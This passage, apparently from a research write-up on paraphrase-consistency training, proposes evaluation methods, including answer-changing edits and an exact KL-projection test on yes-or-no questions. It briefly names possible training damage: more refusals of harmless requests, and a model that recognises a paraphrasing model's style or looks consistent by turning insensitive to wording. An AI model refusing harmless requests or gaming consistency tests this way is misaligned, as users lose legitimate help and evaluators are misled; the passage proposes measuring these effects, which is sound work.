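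Evaluations should measure consistency separately, on new questions with paraphrases that people have checked. Ideally, those paraphrases would come from a different model than the one that wrote the training paraphrases, since the trained model may have learned to recognise that model's style. The test should also include small edits that change the answer, because a model can look consistent by becoming less sensitive to wording. Other tests would reveal further damage, such as worse performance on unrelated subjects, more refusals of harmless requests or less variety in sampled replies.

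Researchers could also test projection more directly on yes-or-no questions, where they can read the model's probabilities and compute the exact KL projection. For any two wordings of a question that have the same right answer, the theory predicts how much projection will lower the average log loss, even if that answer is unknown. Researchers could then train a network to imitate the projection and measure its log loss on new questions. If the loss fell by less than predicted, either the network had not learned the projection accurately or some of the paraphrases had changed the right answer.
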